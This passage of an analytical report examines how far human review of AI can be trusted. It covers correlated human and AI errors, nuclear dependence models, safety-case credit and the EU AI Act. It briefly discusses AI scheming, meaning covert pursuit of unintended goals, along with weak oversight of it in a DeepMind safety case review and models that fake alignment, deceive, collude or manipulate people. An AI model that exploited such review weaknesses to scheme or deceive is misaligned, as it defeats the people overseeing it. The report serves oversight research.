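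There is plenty of evidence for the bias that staged release is meant to prevent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These results show why staged release might help, but they don't measure how much bias it removes.

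One objection to withholding context is that context can make a judgement more accurate. A radiologist who never saw earlier scans would recall more healthy women. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* discusses a reply by Thompson, whose model of the forensic process shows that irrelevant context can lead examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. Context can also cause evidence to be counted twice. If an examiner sees a match partly because the suspect confessed, a jury that hears about both the match and the confession will give the confession too much weight. Recording a judgement at each stage lets the radiologist use the context without hiding its influence.

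### How should two independent judgements become one decision?

Suppose a person and an AI each miss 10% of dangerous cases and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If they act when either flags a case, they miss 10% × 10% = 1% of dangerous cases, but false alarms rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If they act only when both flag it, false alarms fall to 0.25% and misses rise to 19%.

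Arbitration is a compromise in which a third judge decides the cases on which the first two disagree. The table assumes that the arbitrator is as accurate as they are and judges without seeing their answers. Its last column uses the earlier example of shared difficulty, in which each judge misses 2% of easy cases and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of the cases are hard:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses if errors are independent | Misses with shared difficulty |
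| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge alone | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Act if either flags | 9.75% | 1% | 3.6% |
| Act only if both flag | 0.25% | 19% | 16.4% |
| Third judge breaks ties | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Arbitration looks excellent if errors are independent, but it barely improves on one judge when the arbitrator and the original judges find the same cases hard.

Arbitrators also see mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous and the first two judges' errors are independent, the judges will disagree on about 960 cases, of which about 940 will be harmless. An arbitrator may get used to dismissing alarms.

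In the British screening study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration spared thousands of women unnecessary tests but also missed a quarter of the cancers that the human reader or the AI had flagged.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested arbitration on ten existing data sets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. Arbitration combined an AI's answer with that of a person who had worked without it, and when the two disagreed, a second unaided person's answer decided. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases.

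But on the cases the AI got wrong, arbitration was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice and 17 points less accurate than one person working alone. Arbitration gives the AI a vote, so on a yes-or-no question a wrong AI answer is overruled only if both people are right. If each person would be right on 60% of the AI's errors, independently of the other, one person alone would stop 60% of them, but arbitration would stop only 36%.

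The tiebreakers in these data rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, even though they had never seen the AI's answers, which suggests that they and the AI found the same cases hard. By contrast, people who received advice kept their correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. Arbitration is therefore a good way to get more right answers overall, but it does poorly at stopping an AI's errors. Where a mistake could do serious harm, one person's objection should be enough to put the AI's proposal on hold.

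### Losing independence in the discussion

Two people can judge a case separately and then lose the benefit when they discuss it. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish screening study described earlier, radiologists learned of the AI's flags only in the consensus discussion. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by only the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

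So for every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, discussion led to 142 recalls and about five cancers found, compared with 46 recalls and about ten cancers for every 1,000 flagged by the AI alone. The radiologists may have been good at picking out the AI's best flags, but the difference also suggests that they gave a colleague's suspicion too much weight relative to the AI's. Follow-up of the women they didn't recall should show how many cancers they dismissed.

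Hiding the source of each opinion, which might seem fairer, can reduce corrections. When Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether the first opinion came from an AI or a colleague, the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. It is safer to keep both original judgements on record, so that nobody can overwrite them during discussion, and to follow up cases in which one side gave way. Someone who took part in neither judgement could then review a sample.

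### Keeping checkers alert and in practice

If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, someone who checks 200 a day will see a real error about once a week. Planting errors gives the checker more practice and lets the employer measure the checker's performance. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's own, for the reasons given earlier, and someone has to remove any that the checker misses before they do harm.

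A small test can make a checker look more reliable than they are. A checker who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ghanem recommends planted errors and regular practice without AI, and lists several indicators of whether human review is working. They include:

| Indicator | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Answers recorded before the AI's | Many are missing, or they almost never differ from the AI's |
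| Planted errors caught | The share falls over time |
| Errors caught when working without AI | The share falls between tests |
| Time spent on each review | It is shorter than a competent review needs |
| Override rate | It is far below the AI's known error rate |

The override rate is how often the checker rejects the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is wrong on 500 of 10,000 answers and the checker overrides 20. Even if all 20 overrides are correct, the checker has missed 480 errors, or 96%. A high override rate is less informative, because the checker may be rejecting correct answers. The AI's error rate also has to be estimated from evidence other than the checker's decisions.

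*From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, a 2026 review of research on spinal cord stimulation, reports very low override rates. Two authors independently checked 5,719 AI-assisted decisions about which papers to include. One changed four decisions and the other changed nine others. The review attributes the high agreement to the simplicity of most decisions, and the AI may have been right nearly every time. But if all 13 changes were corrections, the first author missed nine errors and the second missed four.

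Checkers who practise without AI lose some of its benefit, but they can practise on old cases with known outcomes without putting patients at risk. Changing how people use the AI may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant. Feedback that encouraged them to think about their own understanding made them leave less of the work to the AI.

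Employers could also rotate checkers between assisted and unaided work, or between different AI systems, so that nobody spends years seeing the same system's mistakes. Rotation is a reasonable precaution against inherited bias, but it would give checkers less time to learn each system's weaknesses.

Ghanem suggests that when there are too many answers to check properly, checking a sample carefully may catch more errors than approving everything quickly. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers a day and ten are wrong. A rushed checker who catches 5% of the errors will stop one every two days on average. A careful checker who reviews a random 100 answers and catches 90% of the errors in them will stop almost one a day. Ghanem's suggestion is still a hypothesis, and sampling suits only reversible decisions, because most errors still go through.

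### What no order of steps can fix

If a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor and an AI that rely on the record may both recommend penicillin, regardless of which answers first.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the new information it brings and a penalty for using it badly. A better order of steps can reduce the penalty, but it can't supply a fact that neither the doctor nor the AI has.

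When a checker and an AI assistant rely on the same data, the checker needs evidence from another source, just as pilots with a blocked instrument need one that doesn't depend on it. A pharmacist, for example, could ask the patient about allergies without looking at the record.

When errors come from shared beliefs, a reviewer with different training may help, such as a pharmacist checking a doctor's prescription or someone from a different specialty checking a diagnosis. But a different job title doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Ghanem makes a similar point about software from different companies, and recommends measuring how often each pair fails together on each type of error. Telling a model to avoid human mistakes is a weaker remedy, and it mostly failed in the forecasting experiments described earlier.

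Checking with a different method can help with both shared beliefs and shared difficulty. A biopsy doesn't depend on whether a tumour is easy to see on a mammogram. In software, Ghanem recommends conventional tools that test a program against fixed rules, because they don't share a language model's assumptions. But these tools find only the faults they were built to find. A tool that detects memory errors won't detect that a program lets the wrong people open a file. If the specification allows that access, even a perfect check against it will pass the program, so somebody has to ask the program's intended users what it is supposed to do.

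Gathering separate evidence for every case would often cost too much. A company could reserve it for facts that the person and the AI both rely on and that would be costly to get wrong. For instance, it could phone a supplier only when an invoice gives a new account number.

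## How much credit can a safety case give to human review?

Hiding the AI's answer or giving a checker separate evidence can make human review more independent, but someone still has to decide how much protection to count on. That decision is often expressed as a number in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI that recommends drug doses. The AI recommends a dangerous dose in 1 case in 100, and a pharmacist reviews every recommendation. The hospital's records show that pharmacists make a dangerous mistake about 1 time in 100. In its safety case, the hospital multiplies the two rates and claims that a dangerous dose will reach a patient in 1 case in 10,000.

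The hospital has used the pharmacists' ordinary error rate in place of their conditional miss rate, so it has assumed independence without saying so.

A qualitative claim can hide the same assumption. "A qualified pharmacist approves every dose" involves no multiplication, but it is reassuring only if pharmacists tend to catch the particular errors the AI makes.

### How nuclear engineers adjust for dependence

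Engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident need to know how likely operators are to fail at two tasks in a row. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. The analyst first estimates N, the chance of failing at the second task if the two tasks were independent. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of failing at the second task after failing at the first:

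| Dependence | Formula | N = 0.1 | N = 0.01 | N = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When N is 0.01, the hospital's estimate of 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 cases rises to about 6 at low dependence, 15 at moderate, 50 at high and 100 at complete dependence.

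Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a)N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. It is as if the cause of the first failure also made the second certain in a fraction a of cases, while in the rest the second person failed at their usual rate. A better checker therefore helps less than one might expect. At low dependence (5%), a pharmacist who is ten times more reliable cuts dangerous doses only from about 6 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000.

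The same formula gives a rough idea of where people and AI fall on this scale, if we use the people's overall error rate as N. The committees of online raters described earlier were wrong on 37.5% of all questions and 63% of those that Claude Sonnet got wrong, so *a* is about 41%. In the British trial of computer-aided detection, readers working without the software missed 25% of all cancers and 57% of those the software missed, so *a* is about 43%. Both figures are much closer to high dependence than to moderate, although neither the raters nor the readers had seen the machine's answers.

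### What sets the level?

*Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) reproduces a table based on THERP that uses four factors: whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time, whether they are in the same place, and whether there are no new cues. If all four apply, dependence between the tasks is complete.

Whaley and colleagues warn against using the table mechanically. An error in one task need not make an error in an unrelated task more likely, even if the same people do both minutes apart in the same room. Different crews can make the same mistake years apart if they share a false belief about what is normal. For the same reason, Whaley and colleagues don't consider a second checker truly independent if the checker shares the operator's mindset.

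SPAR-H is a simpler method that borrows THERP's formulas. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain that THERP treats dependence as normal between small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, so analysts have to justify assuming independence. For larger groups of tasks, they recommend that analysts justify assuming dependence instead. Reviewing an AI's recommendation seems closer to the first situation, because the reviewer and the AI are working on the same decision, often from the same record.

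Whaley and Kelly think dependence between larger tasks comes from a mistaken understanding of the situation, and that new information can break it. Their example is a shut-down reactor that was losing cooling water. Operators might not believe instruments showing the water level falling, but if it kept falling, the pumps would run badly and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judged that this would make the operators reconsider, so they set the dependence between missing the leak and failing to add water at zero. A pharmacist who reads the AI's recommendation and the same patient record gets no such new information.

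Each extra checker earns less credit than the one before. Under a SPAR-H rule for checkers who look over an operator's shoulder, dependence is at least moderate for the second checker and at least high for the third, unless the analyst documents a good reason for a lower level. Suppose an operator and three checkers would each fail 1 time in 100 if they were independent. Their joint failure rate would then be 1 in 100 million. With low dependence for the first checker, moderate for the second and high for the third, it is about 1 in 22,000.

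A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from the cause of the dependence. The analyst works out what the first failure changes for the second person (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*). If both people follow the same faulty procedure and nothing gives them a chance to notice, the second failure is certain. A quick version of the method adds about 0.05 to the chance of the second failure if the first only biases the second person's understanding, and about 0.3 if it gives that person a thoroughly wrong picture. The analyst can leave out the addition if a different crew or a different kind of evidence could correct the mistake.

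### Floors on joint human error

Multiplying enough small probabilities gives an implausibly small result, so nuclear risk models often set a floor, or minimum, on the probability that people make several errors in the same accident. The idea goes back to NRC guidance, *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005). The floor may originally have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked dependence between errors, but they have often treated it as an absolute limit.

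*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. The method includes the floor as a separate event, which represents any dependence the analysts failed to find. It also accounts for operators who misjudge their priorities and work on the wrong problem. It sets the probability of this at 5 in 100,000 if they have more than an hour to recover, and 5 in 10,000 if they have less. The tenfold difference reflects a common assumption that extra staff, who need time to arrive, will fail to correct an error about one time in ten.

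A floor would stop the hospital from claiming a failure rate of 1 in 100 million just by adding pharmacists. But the nuclear values are for trained crews with alarms and emergency procedures, so the hospital would have no good reason to copy them.

### How good are the numbers?

Yang and Park point out that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its degrees of dependence and that it recommended revising them as data became available. More than four decades later, analysts still use the original values.

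The two researchers tried to estimate the values from experiments in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. The estimates are weak because each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Since every pair had at least one, the results also can't show how often dependence was absent.

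The estimates also depend heavily on N. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, a standard value from SPAR-H, because they reasoned that the students' error rates already included the effects of dependence. But the students failed one of the actions in about a third of trials. Using that rate as N for a pair that ended with this action would lower its degree of dependence from 53% to about 30%. Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator to analyse.

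Thornsbury and colleagues criticize traditional methods because they can produce tens of thousands of combinations of errors to assess and often give results that are too pessimistic. With EPRI's method, analysts describe a believable cause that would make a whole group of actions fail, then estimate the chance of that cause. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of its technical basis.

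If a missing kidney test would lead both the AI and the pharmacist to approve too high a dose, the hospital could similarly count how often records lack that test. It would then not need to multiply the AI's error rate by the pharmacist's for that hazard.

### What changes when the first actor is an AI?

THERP's four factors describe people in a control room, but they have rough equivalents for AI review:

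| In a control room | In AI review |
| --- | --- |
| Same crew | Does the reviewer share misconceptions with the AI, or have years of experience with its answers? |
| Close in time | Does the reviewer see the AI's answer before forming a judgement? |
| Same place | Do the reviewer and the AI rely on the same records? |
| No new cues | Does the reviewer have any evidence that the AI neither used nor selected? |

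THERP was meant mainly for cases in which one task affects the next. A person and an AI can also err on the same case because it is hard for both, so hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer isn't enough to justify assuming zero dependence.

An update could also replace the AI's familiar errors overnight with ones the pharmacists have never seen, whereas a crew's habits usually shift slowly. If many hospitals use the same model, they may all get the new error on the same day.

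Online notes on the NRC's guidance, *NUREG-1792*, suggest that analysts of AI-assisted work should also account for two kinds of human error: following the AI when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right. The second matters because a pharmacist who rejected every recommendation would never miss a dangerous dose, but would also delay much correct treatment.

A hospital without its own data would have little reason to assume anything better than high dependence. Its safety case would then credit the pharmacist with stopping about half of the AI's dangerous doses. Even that could be too much credit if the AI's answers sway the pharmacist. A strict worst case would use the upper bound on joint failure described earlier.

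### What evidence would earn more credit?

The hospital can directly measure the share of the AI's errors that pharmacists miss (the conditional miss rate) instead of choosing a level of dependence. If that share is m, the chance that pharmacists catch n errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 10%, they would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. If they do, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

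| Claim about the miss rate | Errors caught in a row | Cases needed if the AI errs once in 100 | Cases needed if the AI errs once in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | 5 | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| Below 10% | 29 | about 2,900 | about 29,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | about 29,900 | about 299,000 |

The hospital needs to know the correct dose in all of these cases to tell which recommendations were wrong. A safer AI makes fewer errors, so the test needs more cases to find enough of them.

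Pharmacists would need a true miss rate well below the claimed one to have a good chance of passing. If their true miss rate is 5%, they will catch 29 errors in a row only about 23% of the time. The hospital could plan a larger test that allows some misses. For example, catching 45 of 46 errors also supports a miss rate below 10%.

If the pharmacists catch all 29 errors in 2,900 cases, the hospital can claim that a dangerous dose gets through in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. This is ten times weaker than its original claim of 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't assume independence. To support the original claim, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a joint failure.

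These calculations work only if the test errors are a random sample of those the AI makes in real use. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted discharge summaries, for instance, were much better at catching unsupported statements than wrongly expanded abbreviations. Testing them on 29 unsupported statements would have provided almost no information about how well they caught the abbreviations. Planted errors can produce a misleading catch rate for the same reason.

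Twenty-nine errors may also be much weaker evidence than they seem. If they all come from one faulty rule about one drug, a pharmacist who spots the first will easily spot the others. The reviewers, workload and procedure in the test should match those in normal use. Results from an especially careful pharmacist on a quiet afternoon are a poor guide to how well review works on a busy night shift.

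### A challenge to Google DeepMind's safety case

Random samples of ordinary errors are less useful if the worry is that an AI might cause harm on purpose. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. An AI under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people.

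*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, challenges this premise. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data to support it, and called it "an intuitive analogy". They also objected that the safety case did not explain how the oversight would work in practice. An AI can produce more work than people can realistically review, and automation bias and fatigue can weaken the reviews they do carry out.

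The reviewers gave two examples of severe harm that required no special skill at concealment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. These accidents show that ordinary controls can fail badly, but they don't show how often human review would stop an AI's harmful actions.

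The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They praised it for laying out its argument unusually explicitly, and DeepMind had identified some related weaknesses itself. But a company that reused the argument for a real decision would still need evidence that its oversight works on an AI.

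### Replacing an assumption with a measurement

Some of the same researchers then tried to build a better argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company's safety case initially borrowed DeepMind's assumption about oversight. The researchers withdrew the assumption because it included no measurable quantity, and wrote that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case".

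The revised claim is that the company's checks will stop at least a stated share of the harmful changes that testers deliberately submit. It specifies how capable the imagined adversary is and limits false alarms to what the staff can handle. It applies to one version of the AI, with particular tools and permissions. After any update, the AI can only propose changes until the company repeats the tests.

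Human review is only one part of these checks. Two people review each safety-relevant change, and neither can be the engineer who gave the AI the task. Reviewers first read the change without the AI's explanation, and the plan includes a trial to test whether they catch more faults this way. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that these rules protect reviewers from influence but don't help them notice faults that are hard to see. The company would therefore also use automated tools and physical limits on the robots.

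This is only a plan for a fictional company. The researchers have not yet gathered the evidence or set the required detection rate, and they present the safety case as a reason to fund more work, not to use the AI.

The company's targets show how little review can do by itself. The company wants the chance of unacceptable harm from scheming through the robots' code to be below 1 in 40,000 over three months. To show that review alone met this target, testers would have to submit about 120,000 harmful changes and see the checks stop every one, on the cautious assumption that the AI will try once in that period.

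Suppose instead that when harmful code gets through, the robots' physical limits fail to prevent harm only once in 1,000 times. The checks could then miss up to 1 attempt in 40, and 119 successful tests in a row would support that. But this assumes that the code most likely to get past the reviewers is no more likely than other harmful code to defeat the physical limits, and the company would need evidence for that too.

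### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, to understand the system's limits, to override its output and to stop it.

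Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure automation bias or the share of the AI's errors that people catch. A company might argue that training and an on-screen warning meet the awareness requirement. Such training only partly worked in Skitka's flight simulator experiments.

The requirement for effective oversight could still lead regulators to ask for measurements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address this requirement. One difficulty is that, for many decisions, nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

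The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But two people working separately may still mistake the same lookalike for the suspect, especially if both know that the AI has reported a match.

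Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

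## Does dependence undo the case for keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted work?

In a human-centred design, AI gives advice and people make the decisions. The safety argument for this arrangement is a chain of five steps:

1. The AI can only advise.
2. A person decides whether to act on the advice.
3. Bad advice therefore does harm only if the person accepts it.
4. Competent people seldom accept bad advice.
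5. The AI's errors therefore seldom do harm.

Dependence weakens the fourth step. People usually defend that step by citing how rarely the person makes mistakes in ordinary work, but that is a poor guide to how the person will do on the cases the AI gets wrong.

A person who adopts an AI's advice without checking it adds no second layer of safety. Suppose an AI gives bad advice in 5% of cases. A doctor follows the advice without thinking in 60% of cases and catches 90% of the errors in the rest. Then 64% of the bad advice gets through (the 60% the doctor never considered, plus a tenth of the other 40%), so it does harm in 3.2% of cases. Someone who knew only the doctor's 90% catch rate would have predicted 0.5%.

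### How much protection could disappear?

In the earlier example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, the joint failure rate was one in ten billion with independence and one in ten with complete dependence. If a shared weakness defeats all ten layers 1% of the time, the joint failure rate is about 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than independence would predict, but still ten times lower than the failure rate of a single layer.

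To see which weaknesses real methods might share, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. The conditions included a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They based their answers on argument and earlier research, not experiments.

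Five of the seven conditions could make all three of the cheapest techniques fail: training on human ratings (RLHF), training on an AI's ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. According to the paper's table, debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

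Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. For one technique, they rule out deception and collusion between AIs as causes of failure in the table but describe both as possible in the text. A list of shared weaknesses also can't show how often the techniques would fail together.

Human review of outputs, which isn't one of the seven techniques, can share a weakness with RLHF. Reviewers may approve the same wrong answers that raters rewarded, as with the knuckle myth. Dung and Mai also point out that a superhuman chatbot could manipulate people even if it couldn't act by itself, so restricting an AI to giving advice doesn't remove every danger.

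A second worry is that the review may be a formality. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight". The organisation can name a reviewer, but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to disagree. If the reviewer approves nearly everything unchanged, the AI may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the approval records alone aren't enough to tell which. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

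People in charge of AI-assisted work can even be wrongly confident in it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, but were more likely to believe their programs were secure.

An organisation that trusts a weak review may also relax its other precautions. If reviewers stop half of an AI's errors, but a company uses a model that makes twice as many because it has reviewers, as many errors get through as with the original model and no review.

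### A partly dependent layer can still be worth having

Independence is a demanding standard, and a reviewer can fall well short of it and still prevent a lot of harm. A worked example from Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, shows this, although they use it to make nearly the opposite point. They want hospitals to test clinicians and a model separately on the same cases before buying the model. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases:

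| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

If the errors were independent, we would expect about seven shared errors, so 15 is about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject any pair with more than 1.2 times the expected number, which would rule out this pair. But the clinicians were right on 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong. If they kept their own judgement after seeing the model's answer, they would stop 80% of its errors.

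The ratio helps a hospital decide whether it may multiply error rates. It is less useful for deciding whether to adopt the model, because the number and severity of the shared errors matter more for that decision. The threshold is also very hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

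A person may also be a better check than a second model. In the comparison described earlier, phi was about 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. A study of 2,133 written medical cases by Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, also found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. Ghanem expects this because people and models learn in different ways from different material. The advantage shrinks if the person reads the model's answer first.

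### Can AI check people instead?

An AI can also check a person's work for mistakes. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) defends this use against a study that judged current models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a model doesn't get tired at night or stop noticing a danger after months of routine, so even a mediocre one can catch hazards that people overlook.

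The paper supports this more with argument than with measurement. In its table, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, so 6% get past both. If the researcher is tired and misses 50%, 15% get past both. These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, which relies on the disputed assumption that the researcher's and the AI's errors are independent.

The claim about tiredness holds up better than the table does. Suppose that the errors of the AI and a rested researcher have a phi of 0.4. They then both miss about 13% of hazards, not 6%. Now suppose that tiredness makes the researcher overlook, at random, some of the hazards they would normally notice:

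| | Share of all hazards | Share of these that the AI catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed even when rested | 20% | about 33% |
| Missed only because of tiredness | 30% | about 79% |

An AI auditor should therefore be much better at catching lapses than the things people find hard. Together, the tired researcher and the AI miss about 20% of hazards, which is worse than the 15% in Radpour's table but far better than the 50% the researcher would miss alone.

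All of this assumes that people act on the warnings. Good evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where OpenAI's GPT-4o read clinicians' electronic notes in the background. A green light meant no concerns, a yellow one offered advice, and a red one required the clinician to read a warning before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician credited the tool with a child's diagnosis she would otherwise have missed, and that a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

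*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The research team included staff of both Penda and OpenAI.

A randomised trial at the same clinics was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients. Reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial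 was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The red warnings may be more informative. A panel of experts examined 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be wholly or mostly sound. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, and therefore at most 21% of the sound ones, and partly followed another 573. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. The panel had more time to think than a clinician with patients waiting, and following a warning in part may sometimes have been enough. Still, the AI's mistakes were clearly not the main obstacle.

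Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. But Korom and colleagues found in testing that clinicians may begin to ignore warnings when there are too many. They also found that clinicians could be uncomfortable changing course if a warning arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient.

An auditor also has to avoid copying the person's mistakes. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, they listed the correct diagnosis less often after seeing the misleading reasoning. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions.

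GPT-4o, the model used in the Kenyan clinics, did worst, and its accuracy fell by almost 30 points. It repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts thought could lead to a patient's death. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, showed no meaningful fall in accuracy and repeated 11% of those suggestions at its higher reasoning setting. This weakness therefore varies widely between models and may be becoming less common, but a hospital would have to test for it.

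### Does the second judge have to be a person?

If safety needs independent checks, another kind of check might work better than human review. Ghanem considers different AI models, conventional software tools and mathematical proof as alternatives.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment mentioned earlier, is a good test of the first. The researchers made 69 attempts using combinations of five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. They ran each program on a million cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of these, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

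Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the gain for a typical program was much smaller.

The results for the groups were also close to all or nothing. About 68% of them never failed, and nearly all the others failed about 419 cases, because at least two of their three programs shared a fault. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' systems.

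Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

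Ghanem infers three limits from such results. Models from different companies may have learned from much the same public code, so having different makers is weak evidence that they are independent. An attack that fools one model often fools others. All the models judge the program against a specification they didn't write, however many of them vote.

Conventional tools and proofs avoid the first two problems for the faults they cover, and automated checking can find many flaws without human help. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working alone found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about.

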